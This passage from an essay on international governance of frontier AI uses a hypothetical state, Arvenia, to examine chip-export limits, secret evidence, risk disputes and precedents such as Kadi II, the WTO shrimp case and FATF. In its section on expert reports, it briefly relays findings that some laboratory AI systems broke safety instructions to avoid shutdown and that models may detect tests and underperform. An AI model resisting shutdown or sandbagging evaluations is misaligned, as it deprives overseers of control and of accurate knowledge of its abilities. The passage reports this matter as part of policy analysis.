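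Article IV is working better, though countries disagree about it too. Chatham House says the treaty still helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully under inspection. At the conference, Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites that were under international safeguards, while many other states wanted to express concern that Iran had broken its own safeguards agreement. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* describes opposed visions of the treaty, with many countries insisting that disarmament and peaceful use matter as much as stopping the spread of weapons. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) found that countries were still divided on all three.

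According to a 2026 commentary from Uppsala University, it is almost impossible to argue that members are meaningfully upholding any of the three. This seems too harsh a judgment of efforts to limit the spread of weapons. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Those who argue for having few AI developers would hope for a similar result.

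It also explains why a state might stay in the treaty after the nuclear powers have let it down. Each country that gives up the bomb gets the same restraint from its neighbours, so the exchange among the states without nuclear weapons is still fair. Arvenia could gain in the same way if a members-only rule also stopped a hostile neighbour from building frontier AI. This would give Arvenia a reason to obey the rule but would not justify the members' exemption.

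Peaceful use would be harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without having a bomb, but a model that can design a new medicine may also be able to design a virus. A state that gives up frontier AI may therefore lose more of the peaceful benefits, and the members would have to share more to compensate.

The excluded states would also need a firmer promise than Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no deadline and no penalty for delay. For example, the members' right to build could expire after five years unless most of the excluded states voted to renew it. The excluded states could then end the exemption without leaving the treaty, which states without nuclear weapons have never been able to do.

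## Secret evidence and disputed estimates of risk

Suppose Arvenia stops believing what the four chip-making states say about the danger. The four say that terrorists have tried to rent computing power in Arvenia, and that a model trained on more than 10,000 chips could help them design a deadly virus. Arvenia asks the four how they know. They refuse to publish their evidence about the terrorists because it would expose an informant. They do publish most of their research on what such models can do, but experts who have read all of it still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

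Secrecy and disagreement need different remedies. If Arvenia could hear the informant's story, it might find it convincing or notice a flaw in it. But showing the experts more papers will not help if they disagree about evidence they all have.

Secret evidence and disputed estimates of risk don't in themselves make the four's reason unacceptable. Arvenia can agree that an engineered virus would kill its own people and still doubt that its data centre makes one more likely. But the four can't overcome that doubt just by asking for trust. They would never close one of their own data centres because the general who rules Arvenia said his spies had found evidence of a threat, so by Forst's test of reciprocity they can't expect Arvenia to close one on their word. Both sides might accept an independent judge to examine the evidence, whichever side's spies collected it.

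### Reasons without the evidence

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. The European Union then froze his assets. When the EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008, nobody had shown him the evidence or even told him the reasons, according to a press release from the law firm Carter-Ruck (2013). The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, read his reply and kept him on the EU's list.

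Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled for him in Kadi II. The court accepted that the Commission had by then given him reasons and a chance to answer them, but found that the Commission had not shown any of the reasons to be true.

The court held that an authority must give a listed person at least a summary of its reasons, which must be specific to him, let him reply, and then examine the reasons carefully and impartially. If he goes to court, the authority must prove the reasons, and he does not have to disprove them. The authority need not produce everything it has, and a single reason is enough if it is detailed, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the freeze.

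Security may justify keeping evidence from the listed person, but not from the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is warranted. If it is, they can give him a summary of the evidence, and they must consider how far to discount evidence he has had no chance to answer. If it isn't, and the authority still won't show him the evidence, they decide the case without it. A practitioner's note, European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), points out that the court gives the listed person no part in deciding whether the secrecy is warranted.

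The UN committee had given five reasons for listing Kadi. One was that he owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The court rejected this as too vague because the committee named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The other four were specific enough for him to answer. One of these was that an attack on an American facility might have been planned at a Bosnian bank he partly owned. Kadi replied with auditors' reports on the bank and pointed out that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about any such plot. The Commission had no evidence to rebut this because the UN committee had sent it only the summary. Another reason concerned a man Kadi had hired in 1992. The court thought this might have justified listing him in 2002, but was too old to do so by 2008 without further support.

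This standard would require the four to say more than that "certain parties" in Arvenia had sought dangerous amounts of computing power. If they said that a particular company had tried to rent 3,000 chips in March under a false name, Arvenia could investigate and might find that the company was a film studio.

Kadi could go to a court with power over the authority that had frozen his assets. Arvenia has no such court in which to challenge an American export rule, though an Arvenian company could probably rely on the Kadi judgment if the EU sanctioned it to enforce a training cap. The European judges could stop the EU from acting without the United States' evidence, but they could not make the United States hand it over.

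The UN has a weaker procedure. In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to consider requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all the committee's members decide otherwise or the case goes to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can use its veto.

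Petitioners have succeeded more often than these powers might suggest. In an early United Nations count, 64 completed cases had led to the removal of 46 people and 28 companies or other organisations from the list. If no case covered more than one person, at least 46 of the 64 petitions (72%) succeeded. Kadi's petition was among the successes, and the committee removed him in October 2012, nine months before the European judgment. By 2024 the office had completed 106 cases, according to the United Nations (2024).

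However, the Ombudsperson cannot compel governments to cooperate. In its first report, in 2011, the office complained that it lacked access to classified evidence and that petitioners did not know which states had accused them. A resolution that June was meant to improve both. But the United Nations (2021) reported that ten years later one state still said it would stop the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so they had to talk by video. The European judges held that the procedure did not amount to effective judicial protection.

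### Evidence that would help attackers

Some evidence is secret because the information itself is dangerous. For example, proof that a model can help design a virus might contain part of the design. Arvenia's own government would presumably not want that published.

Evidence of this kind can become safe to publish later. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), describes software flaws that AI models discovered that year. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Publishing such a flaw before programmers repair it helps criminals, but publishing it afterwards is fairly harmless and lets anyone see how capable the model was.

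Nobody can remove people's vulnerability to a virus in a few weeks, so evidence about viruses may have to stay secret for much longer. An expert from Arvenia could still watch a model take a test in a secure laboratory, with the most dangerous steps of its answers hidden. This might show the expert that the model can do what the four say it can, without revealing how to do it.

### Answering for a claim afterwards

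The four may sometimes want to act before anyone can test their evidence properly. Buchanan and Keohane considered a harder case, preventive war, which is military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Bombing another country's data centre to stop that country from building superintelligence would be an example.

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposes that a government wanting to start a preventive war should first make a contract with a diverse group of states. The government would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance that an impartial body would examine its claims afterwards. If the claims proved false or the force excessive, it would face sanctions. A government that expects such an examination has less to gain from bluffing. States that had wrongly opposed the action would also be liable, and might have to pay for reconstruction,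 as Banta explains in *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018). If the Security Council blocked the war, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

The United States had invaded Iraq the year before, saying it had to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) records that searches afterwards found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. The American government had presented some of its evidence before the invasion, in February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings and showed satellite photographs to the Security Council. But it had not agreed to let anyone judge that evidence after the war, or to pay if the evidence was wrong.

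Iraq is therefore a good argument for the second half of the scheme. Powell's presentation was far more detailed than the summary Kadi received, and its main claims were still false. A government could reasonably doubt them in 2003. Arvenia can cite Iraq whenever the four ask it to trust their spies. The example does not show that the four are wrong, but it is a fair reason to want a penalty in writing.

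Critics doubt that penalties would work. Banta reports the philosopher David Luban's objection that the necessary institutions do not exist and may not for a long time. Others say that only something close to a world government could bind the strongest states. Buchanan replies that strong states have a reason to submit because they need credibility and allies. Peter Sutch worries that proposals like the coalition of democracies would give some countries special rights to govern others.

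Banta himself objects that the scheme neglects what happens after a war. He imagines an invasion of Iraq that followed all its procedures and concludes that it would probably still have done too much harm. This objection has less force against chip limits, because if the four turned out to be wrong, they could lift the limit and pay Arvenia for its lost harvests. The scheme may therefore suit chip limits better than the wars it was designed for.

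But it is harder to find out who was right about AI than about Iraq, where inspectors could look for weapons. If ten years pass with no AI disaster, the four will say that the limit worked and Arvenia will say that there was never any danger. Even if an estimate of a 1% chance were correct, there would usually be no disaster. The four should therefore have to make some claims that a later test could refute, for example that a model trained on 12,000 chips could guide a biology student through a particular step in making a virus. A secure laboratory could check that within a year or two, and if the claim failed, the four would owe Arvenia compensation.

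### What the experts agree on

Two international groups assessed the open evidence in 2026. The governments that met at an AI safety summit at Bletchley in Britain started the older project, which produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a finding.

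The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but it does not conclude that novices can now make them. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, says the report found substantial uncertainty about how much the models' abilities increase the actual danger, since producing such weapons is difficult in practice. The report also covers loss of control. Its contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate, but they largely agree that present methods of managing risk are insufficient.

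The UN's panel has 40 members from every region. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

The UN panel is most certain about the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Criminals have already used AI this way, and the best score on a test of models' ability to reproduce known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel is much less certain about biological risks. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents, but the panel says the extent of this risk is poorly understood.

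On loss of control, it says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratories some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It forecasts that the risk will grow significantly as people give these systems more freedom to act, but does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, similarly finds that the pressures are rising but the triggers and likelihood of catastrophic risks remain uncertain.

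Arvenia should not count the two big reports as independent evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN's panel, whose report cites the first repeatedly. The reports are better evidence of what informed people currently agree on than of two groups reaching the same answer separately.

### Does it matter who sat on the panel?

An excluded state may suspect that Americans exaggerate the danger to keep others out of the market. It would have a harder time suspecting this of a panel that the United States voted against and that has members from Iran, Russia, China, Burkina Faso and Senegal. Of the five countries that the November 2026 chip rule names, Singapore and Brazil each have a member on the panel, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have none.

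This makes the panel's findings easier to share, but it doesn't mean the members' countries accept them. The members serve in a personal capacity, so the Iranian member cannot agree to anything on Iran's behalf. The report also expresses a "broad consensus" that doesn't require members to endorse every point, and an outsider can't tell who had doubts about the passage on loss of control. Britain had asked the panel to agree on how it would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. If panels also published dissents, with names where members were willing, a government could see whether the doubts came mainly from members from countries like its own.

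Nationality does not guarantee independence either, since Arvenia's general could nominate his cousin. Ukraine abstained from the vote because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.

A panel also can't share evidence it doesn't have. The UN's panel reviews existing research, and it says that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Models may also detect a test and perform below their ability, in which case the developers may not know what the models can do either. Military uses are outside the panel's mandate, so it can't help Malaysia judge the American claim that Chinese companies might train military models on chips in foreign data centres.

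### What a sceptic may still reject

A reasonable sceptic in Arvenia should probably accept that AI helps people break into computers, and that nobody knows how to reliably control highly autonomous systems. At the report's launch, Bengio, who is well placed to judge, gave a serious warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves, according to the United Nations (2026). But science could lack that guarantee whether the risk is large or tiny, and the argument that few developers are safer than many depends on how big each developer's risk is.

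The sceptic may also agree that the danger is real but still reject the rule. The UN's panel is not supposed to recommend policies, and nothing in its report implies that 10,000 chips is the right limit or that Arvenia should be the one to stop.

But she can't treat her own low estimate as the default. If Arvenia opens its centre because its experts think the danger is close to nil, it imposes their estimate on neighbours who disagree, much as the four impose theirs on Arvenia by keeping the limit.

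Experts' disagreement about the risk sometimes gives a person no reason to reject the limit. Suppose that losing the crop forecasts under the limit would raise an Arvenian farmer's chance of dying this year by 1 in 50,000, because some harvests would fail without warning. Serious estimates of how much the full 15,000-chip centre would raise her chance of dying from an engineered virus range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even the lowest estimate is higher than the risk from losing the forecasts, so she is safer with the limit whichever estimate is right.

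If the lowest serious estimate is 1 in a million, the limit lowers her risk on some estimates and raises it on others. The four should then look for a less harmful precaution. Suppose inspections would prevent the danger just as well as the limit and, by delaying a few forecasts, raise her chance of dying by only 1 in 5 million. On every estimate, she would be safer with inspections than with either the limit or no precaution.

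Both sides will argue about which estimates are serious. The four might dismiss the low ones, and Arvenia could no doubt find a professor who puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A broad panel would be most useful here, because it could say which figures an informed person might defend, even though it can't establish the true one.

The four can fairly answer that they can't wait for the experts to agree. The UN's panel warns that by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it, and Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait (United Nations, 2026). This justifies acting on a disputed estimate for now, but not making the rule permanent, since later evidence may favour Arvenia.

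### A scheme for disclosure

The four could use these ideas in a scheme with four parts: a public summary, a confidential briefing for outsiders' experts, an independent review, and an expiry date. An emergency order that lasts a month might need only the summary, but a limit that leaves a third of Arvenia's data centre empty for years should need all four parts.

In the public summary, the four would explain what the danger is, why the limit is 10,000 and not 20,000, how confident they are, and where their own experts disagree. Any accusation against a particular country would need enough detail for that country to answer it. A list of seized shipments with dates would be enough, but a bare statement that Malaysia presents "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" would not. Both the general and a farmers' union could answer the summary, but neither could check whether it was accurate, and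 Powell's presentation shows how much such checks matter.

In the confidential briefing, experts chosen by Arvenia would see the secret evidence in a secure room. They could tell their government which claims had convinced them, but not repeat the details. Ideally they would also test the models themselves. Chatham House criticised the American directive of June 2026 partly because restricting foreign safety institutes' access weakens the evidence countries need to share. The UN's panel says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so excluded states might have to hire a team together. Even a good team would see only what the four decided to show it. Arvenians would also have to trust experts who could not explain their verdict, which would be uncomfortable if the general had picked them.

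Independent reviewers could ask for the rest. They could be the panel already suggested for hearing challenges, with a few members cleared to see secret material. The rules of Kadi II would work well here: the four would have to prove their claims, and the reviewers would give less weight to evidence that Arvenia had not been able to answer and disregard any claim the four refused to support. The UN Ombudsperson's 60-day rule would be less useful, because it lets the committee overturn a recommendation only if all its members agree. Unanimity is difficult for the 15 Security Council members who sit on the committee, but it would be easy for four states that wrote the limit together.

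An intelligence service might still prefer losing the case to revealing its informant. A real danger would go unregulated, and Arvenia's neighbours would bear part of the risk. The reviewers also couldn't settle honest disagreement about the future. They could find out whether the informant exists and whether the engineers calculated correctly, but if the remaining estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, they could only say that it was defensible either to support the limit or to reject it.

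That is the main reason for an expiry date. The limit might lapse after two years unless the four produced fresh evidence, much as the court in Kadi II would not accept a 1992 hiring decision as sufficient grounds in 2008. The four would also have to report whether their earlier claims had proved correct and pay compensation for any that had not, as Buchanan and Keohane propose for wars. If the four were wrong, Arvenia would still lose two years of forecasts, and compensation would come too late for any farmer who had starved. A limit that everyone needs could also lapse because of a missed deadline or a quarrel over money.

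Somebody would also have to decide whether the fresh evidence was good enough. If the four decided, they could renew the limit every two years indefinitely. The reviewers could stop them when the evidence was plainly bad, but not when reasonable people disagreed about it. Giving Arvenia and the other constrained states a share in that decision would mean giving them a vote.

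## What outsiders have gained from hearings and reasons without votes

Outsiders have sometimes changed a powerful country's rule by demanding a hearing or a better reason, though the four chip-making states could refuse Arvenia a hearing as well as a vote. Cases from trade, banking and medicine give some idea of when such demands work.

### Shrimp and turtles

Sea turtles drown in the nets that trawlers drag for shrimp. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch, lets most of them out. The United States already required its own trawlers to use the device, and in May 1996 it in effect banned shrimp from every country that did not require it, as Shaffer (2017) explains in *International trade—WTO—quantitative restrictions—environmental protection—endangered species*. Malaysian fishermen had no vote in Congress, but they had to follow its rules or lose their American customers. India,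 Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that October.

The case reached the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, which accepted in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998) that a country may restrict trade to protect turtles, but found that the United States had done so unfairly. American officials expected other countries to copy the American programme, whatever the conditions in their own waters. They had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate with the four complainants. A country that applied for certification had no formal chance to be heard or to answer the arguments against it. If officials turned it down, it got no written reasons and could not appeal.

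The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. From 1999, a country could qualify with a different programme if that programme protected turtles about as well. Officials had to tell a government their provisional view, explain it and invite a reply before they decided. The United States also began talks with countries around the Indian Ocean on an agreement to protect turtles.

Malaysia wanted the ban lifted, and in October 2000 it asked the WTO to find that these changes were not enough. A year later the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, and could keep the ban in the meantime. Malaysia had won a fair procedure and a more flexible rule, but it still could not sell its shrimp in the United States without meeting US conditions.

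The case also made it a little easier for people other than governments to be heard. The original panel had refused to consider unsolicited information from environmental groups. The Appellate Body reversed this, and according to a WTO summary, panels may now accept or reject such information as they see fit. An Arvenian farmers' union would want at least this chance to have its information considered.

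This is good evidence that a hearing can change a rule, but Malaysia was not fully an excluded state. It belonged to the WTO, and the United States had promised all members not to ban their goods without a good reason. The United States could not block the ruling either, because a WTO report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the United States had ignored the ruling, the four could have asked for permission to raise tariffs on American goods. Complying was also fairly easy, since the United States could go on protecting turtles. The case took five years from the first complaint to the last ruling, and Arvenia's chips would be out of date after that long.

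### A blacklist for banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a harder test because it has judged countries that do not belong to it. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and by 2000 it had about 30 members. That June it listed 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and Nauru, and it added eight more in 2001. None of the 23 had a vote on FATF's 25 criteria, and FATF did not list its own members, however weak their laws were.

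FATF gave these countries a limited hearing. It sent each one a draft report, took comments and met the country's officials. But the countries could argue only about whether they met the criteria, and had no real opportunity to argue that a criterion was unfair or that members should face the same treatment.

All 23 eventually got off the list. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama were the first, in June 2001, and Myanmar was the last, in October 2006. They generally got off by passing the laws that FATF wanted, while the criteria stayed much the same. A defender of the list would say that its purpose was to get these places to change their laws, and some of them had been selling secrecy to criminals.

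FATF did change how it listed countries, partly because it wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to assess countries' anti-money-laundering laws. In 2002 the boards of both institutions agreed to try this, on the understanding that FATF would not start another round of blacklisting during the trial. Countries on the list had votes on those boards, though small ones.

Under the later process, assessors visit a country, and its government comments on their draft report before FATF or one of its regional partner bodies adopts it. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and puts it on a public "grey list", a milder category than the blacklist. The country then reports on its progress several times a year, and FATF sends a team to check the reforms before removing it from the list. FATF said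 that by October 2018 it had publicly identified 68 countries and removed 55 of them.

FATF members can now end up on the grey list too. Iceland spent a year on it from October 2019, and South Africa was on it from February 2023 to October 2025. This is a gain by Forst's test of reciprocity, because members now accept treatment they used to reserve for others. In 2024, FATF decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one.

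Being on the list is expensive for a country even when FATF does not ask anyone to punish it. In a 2021 IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The effect of the list is hard to separate from the effect of whatever put the country on it, but governments clearly want to get off.

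Listed countries want to get off the FATF list because banks in New York and London read it. If Arvenia published a list of careless chip-making states, no bank would notice. FATF's members also decide which countries have done enough to leave, so a listed country has nobody independent to turn to, not even an official like the UN Ombudsperson.

### Administrative law without a world government

The legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart look for a pattern in cases like these in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observe that much of what looks like diplomacy is administration. Officials certify shrimp or put countries on lists, and their decisions affect people who never elected them. Most countries use administrative law to control such officials at home. If a city wants to close a restaurant, for example, it may have to warn the owner,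 listen to her, tell her why, and defend its decision in court.

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart ask global bodies, and national officials whose decisions affect people abroad, to give people notice of a decision before it is final, a chance to comment, written reasons, and independent review. These requirements are close to Pettit's preconditions of contestation.

The table applies these procedures to three rules. It also covers whether the rule-makers accept the same restriction themselves, a question that comes from Forst and is not usually part of administrative law.

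| Rule | Comment before the decision | Written reasons | Independent review | Same restriction for the rule-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shrimp ban, 1996 | No | No | Yes, at the WTO | Yes |
| US shrimp ban, from 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the WTO | Yes |
| FATF blacklist, 2000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FATF grey list today | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | No, only afterwards | Yes, but brief | No | No |

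FATF's blacklist had better procedures in 2000 than the first US shrimp ban, but the shrimp exporters gained more from complaining. They got the United States to accept turtle protection programmes other than its own, while blacklisted countries had to meet FATF's criteria as written. The obvious difference is that American officials had to defend the substance of their rule before independent judges, whereas FATF's members only had to explain theirs to the countries they were applying it to.

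The Indian international lawyer B. S. Chimni has warned that global administrative law can make unfair rules look respectable, though it can also help weak countries resist them. FATF is an example of both. Its later procedures are much fairer, but they also make it harder for a small country to complain that a few rich governments wrote the standards.

Even the weaker procedures would improve the American chip rules somewhat. The diffusion rule at least allowed comments before most of it applied, but the November 2026 rule did not. If the United States had first sent Malaysia its evidence of diversion, Malaysia could have responded to it or arrested suspects.

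### When one institution has to answer another

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect patents on medicines, generally for 20 years. In the late 1990s this looked disastrous for countries with many AIDS patients. The patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient a year, and in early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered copies for about $350.

Faude and Große-Kreul (2020), in *Let’s Justify! How Regime Complexes Enhance the Normative Legitimacy of Global Governance*, use Forst's theory to explain what happened next. An institution set up for one purpose tends to accept only reasons that serve it. At the WTO, someone could argue that a rule was bad for trade or for inventors, but the complaint that people were dying for lack of medicine seemed to be a matter for the World Health Organization (WHO). Developing countries and campaign groups got the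 WHO to monitor how TRIPS affected public health, and its findings put pressure on the WTO to justify the patent rules in terms of health.

In November 2001 the WTO's members, meeting in Doha, unanimously declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" them from protecting public health. The declaration confirmed that a government may license a local company to make a patented drug without the owner's consent and decide for itself when to do so.

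Faude and Große-Kreul see this as progress in reciprocity, because the WTO could no longer decide alone which reasons counted. They treat reciprocity as a matter of degree, so even a dispute between two institutions is better than one ignoring the other. But they concede that the bodies where such justifications emerge are "highly exclusive", made up mostly of political, legal and technical experts. The progress is therefore small by the test of generality. Patients did not take part themselves, although some participants argued on their behalf.

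An event shortly before the meeting shows how the test of reciprocity can work. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic unless the company cut the price. This made it difficult for American negotiators to tell countries with millions of AIDS patients that patents had to come first.

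The Doha Declaration is still a poor test of whether reasons can work without votes, because developing countries had votes. The WTO's members decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked a decision, and the United States and Europe badly wanted their agreement to a new round of trade talks. Some developing countries also had bargaining power from their drug industries. Brazil had been getting lower prices by threatening to make AIDS drugs itself, and Indian companies could supply much of the world.

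Poor countries without drug factories gained less. A licence to make a drug is no use to a country that cannot make it, and the Doha meeting left this problem for later. In 2003 the members agreed that such a country could import copies made under licence elsewhere, but the procedure was so cumbersome that for years only Rwanda completed a purchase, buying AIDS drugs from Canada. Countries that can't make chips face a similar problem.

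Faude and Große-Kreul also describe a case in which an outsider came closer to succeeding by reasons alone. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has no vote at the WTO. In 2005 it feared that new trade rules would disrupt food aid, and it bought an advertisement in the *Financial Times* to say so on the first day of a WTO meeting in Hong Kong. Ten years later, after a hard fight, the members decided that feeding people in an emergency takes priority over trade, and that humanitarian agencies decide what counts as an emergency. Friendly governments must have helped, since only members could adopt the decision, but an outsider had raised the objection and gained the power to judge when the exception applies.

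Arvenia could try something similar. If the UN's agriculture agency measured how many harvests had been lost because of the 10,000-chip limit, the four would have to explain why the limit was worth those losses, and they could hardly say that harvests were not their responsibility. They could still ignore the agency, and their group, unlike the WTO, has no other members who might take the agency's side.

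### Two days in Geneva

Every country may speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by saying that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*.

The Dialogue has very little power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes it as a platform for discussion that meets for up to two days a year and covers only civilian AI. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments don't have to answer questions there, and nobody can order them to change a rule. The United States could also say that its military reasons for the later chip rule were outside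 the Dialogue's civilian remit.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, as did more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the governments' session, most countries could speak for three minutes, and heads of state and regional groups for five, before the microphones switched off automatically. Three minutes for each of 163 delegations comes to more than eight hours, so the limit was reasonable, but it left no time to question anybody. The early speakers included the leaders of Estonia, Georgia, Libya, Luxembourg and Eswatini. Libya's Mohamed Menfi asked for African countries to participate effectively in designing the rules that will govern them. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, came close to defining contestation when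 he asked for rules that people could audit and remedies they could use.

Export controls seem an obvious subject for such a meeting. While the UN was planning the Dialogue, the G77, a large group of developing countries, asked it to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" (usually sanctions and similar restrictions) affect their ability to develop AI. But the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva, does not mention such measures or export controls. In it, the G77 asks for training, money, technology and fair access to data and digital infrastructure.

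This may have been sensible. Members of the group disagree about much, and many want American investment. Most governments also had other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the consultations before the meeting they ranked building their own capacity first, while nearly every other kind of participant put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that countries did not even share a commitment to human rights as the basis for AI rules, and that access to AI was the one recurring theme likely to produce commitments. But if nobody asks the United States to explain its chip rules, it can avoid explaining them without having to refuse.

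The American government had little wish to be asked. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a summit in India that February that the Dialogue was among the international forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the speech as a rejection of global governance. According to Brookings, the United States did take part in Geneva, but only at working level.

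On September 8 the Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw countries converging: AI could do a lot for development; large gaps in computing power and skills decide who benefits; people's rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government can govern AI alone. Hardly anyone could reasonably reject these points, but none of them would help Malaysia get a chip licence. The United States still issued the November rule two months later.

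The next Dialogue, on May 3 and 4, 2027 in New York, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its Co-Chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. One Co-Chair is from South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips, and the other is from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which was on FATF's blacklist in 2000. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether there will be a third meeting.

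It would be unfair to expect a new forum to change anyone's law in five months, since the World Food Programme waited ten years. But the Food Programme was objecting to rules where members were writing them, while countries in Geneva could object to American chip rules only in a place where nobody writes or reviews them.

### Pressure and persuasion

In every case that ended well for outsiders, they had some power besides their arguments. The shrimp exporters could take their case to a tribunal. Developing countries at Doha could refuse to agree to trade talks, and some could make the drugs themselves. A cynic might conclude that the reasoning made no difference.

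The results suggest that reasons affected who gained. A government that protests successfully on its own usually gets something only for itself. But the revised shrimp scheme gave a hearing to every exporting country, including those that had never complained, and the Doha Declaration covered every WTO member, including those too poor to threaten anyone. It is hard to accept an argument about fairness for Brazil and then refuse it for Rwanda. Pressure from the stronger outsiders seems to have made the rule-makers listen, and having to give general reasons then spread some of the benefit to weaker outsiders.

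Malaysia and Thailand, two of the countries that challenged the shrimp ban, are also among the five named in the November 2026 chip rule. In principle they could go back to the WTO, whose rules cover bans on exports as well as imports. China complained there about American chip controls in December 2022. The United States answered that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge, and WTO rules contain a broad exception for security. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing.

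Without a tribunal, these countries would have to rely more on what they can offer or build. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that the UN's approach cannot bind the United States or China, and suggests that other countries pool their computing power to depend less on those two. Brazil's national AI plan, for instance, supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Such cooperation would help with modest models, but the partners would still have to buy their chips from others. Chinese models that anyone can download are a more immediate alternative, and they give the United States a reason to keep its own models available.

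Both great powers are also recruiting partners. By July 2026, Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants at a Brookings meeting that month said many of Pax Silica's signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models after the US government held back Fable 5. A country with minerals or a useful port may well get that reassurance, but only as a favour.
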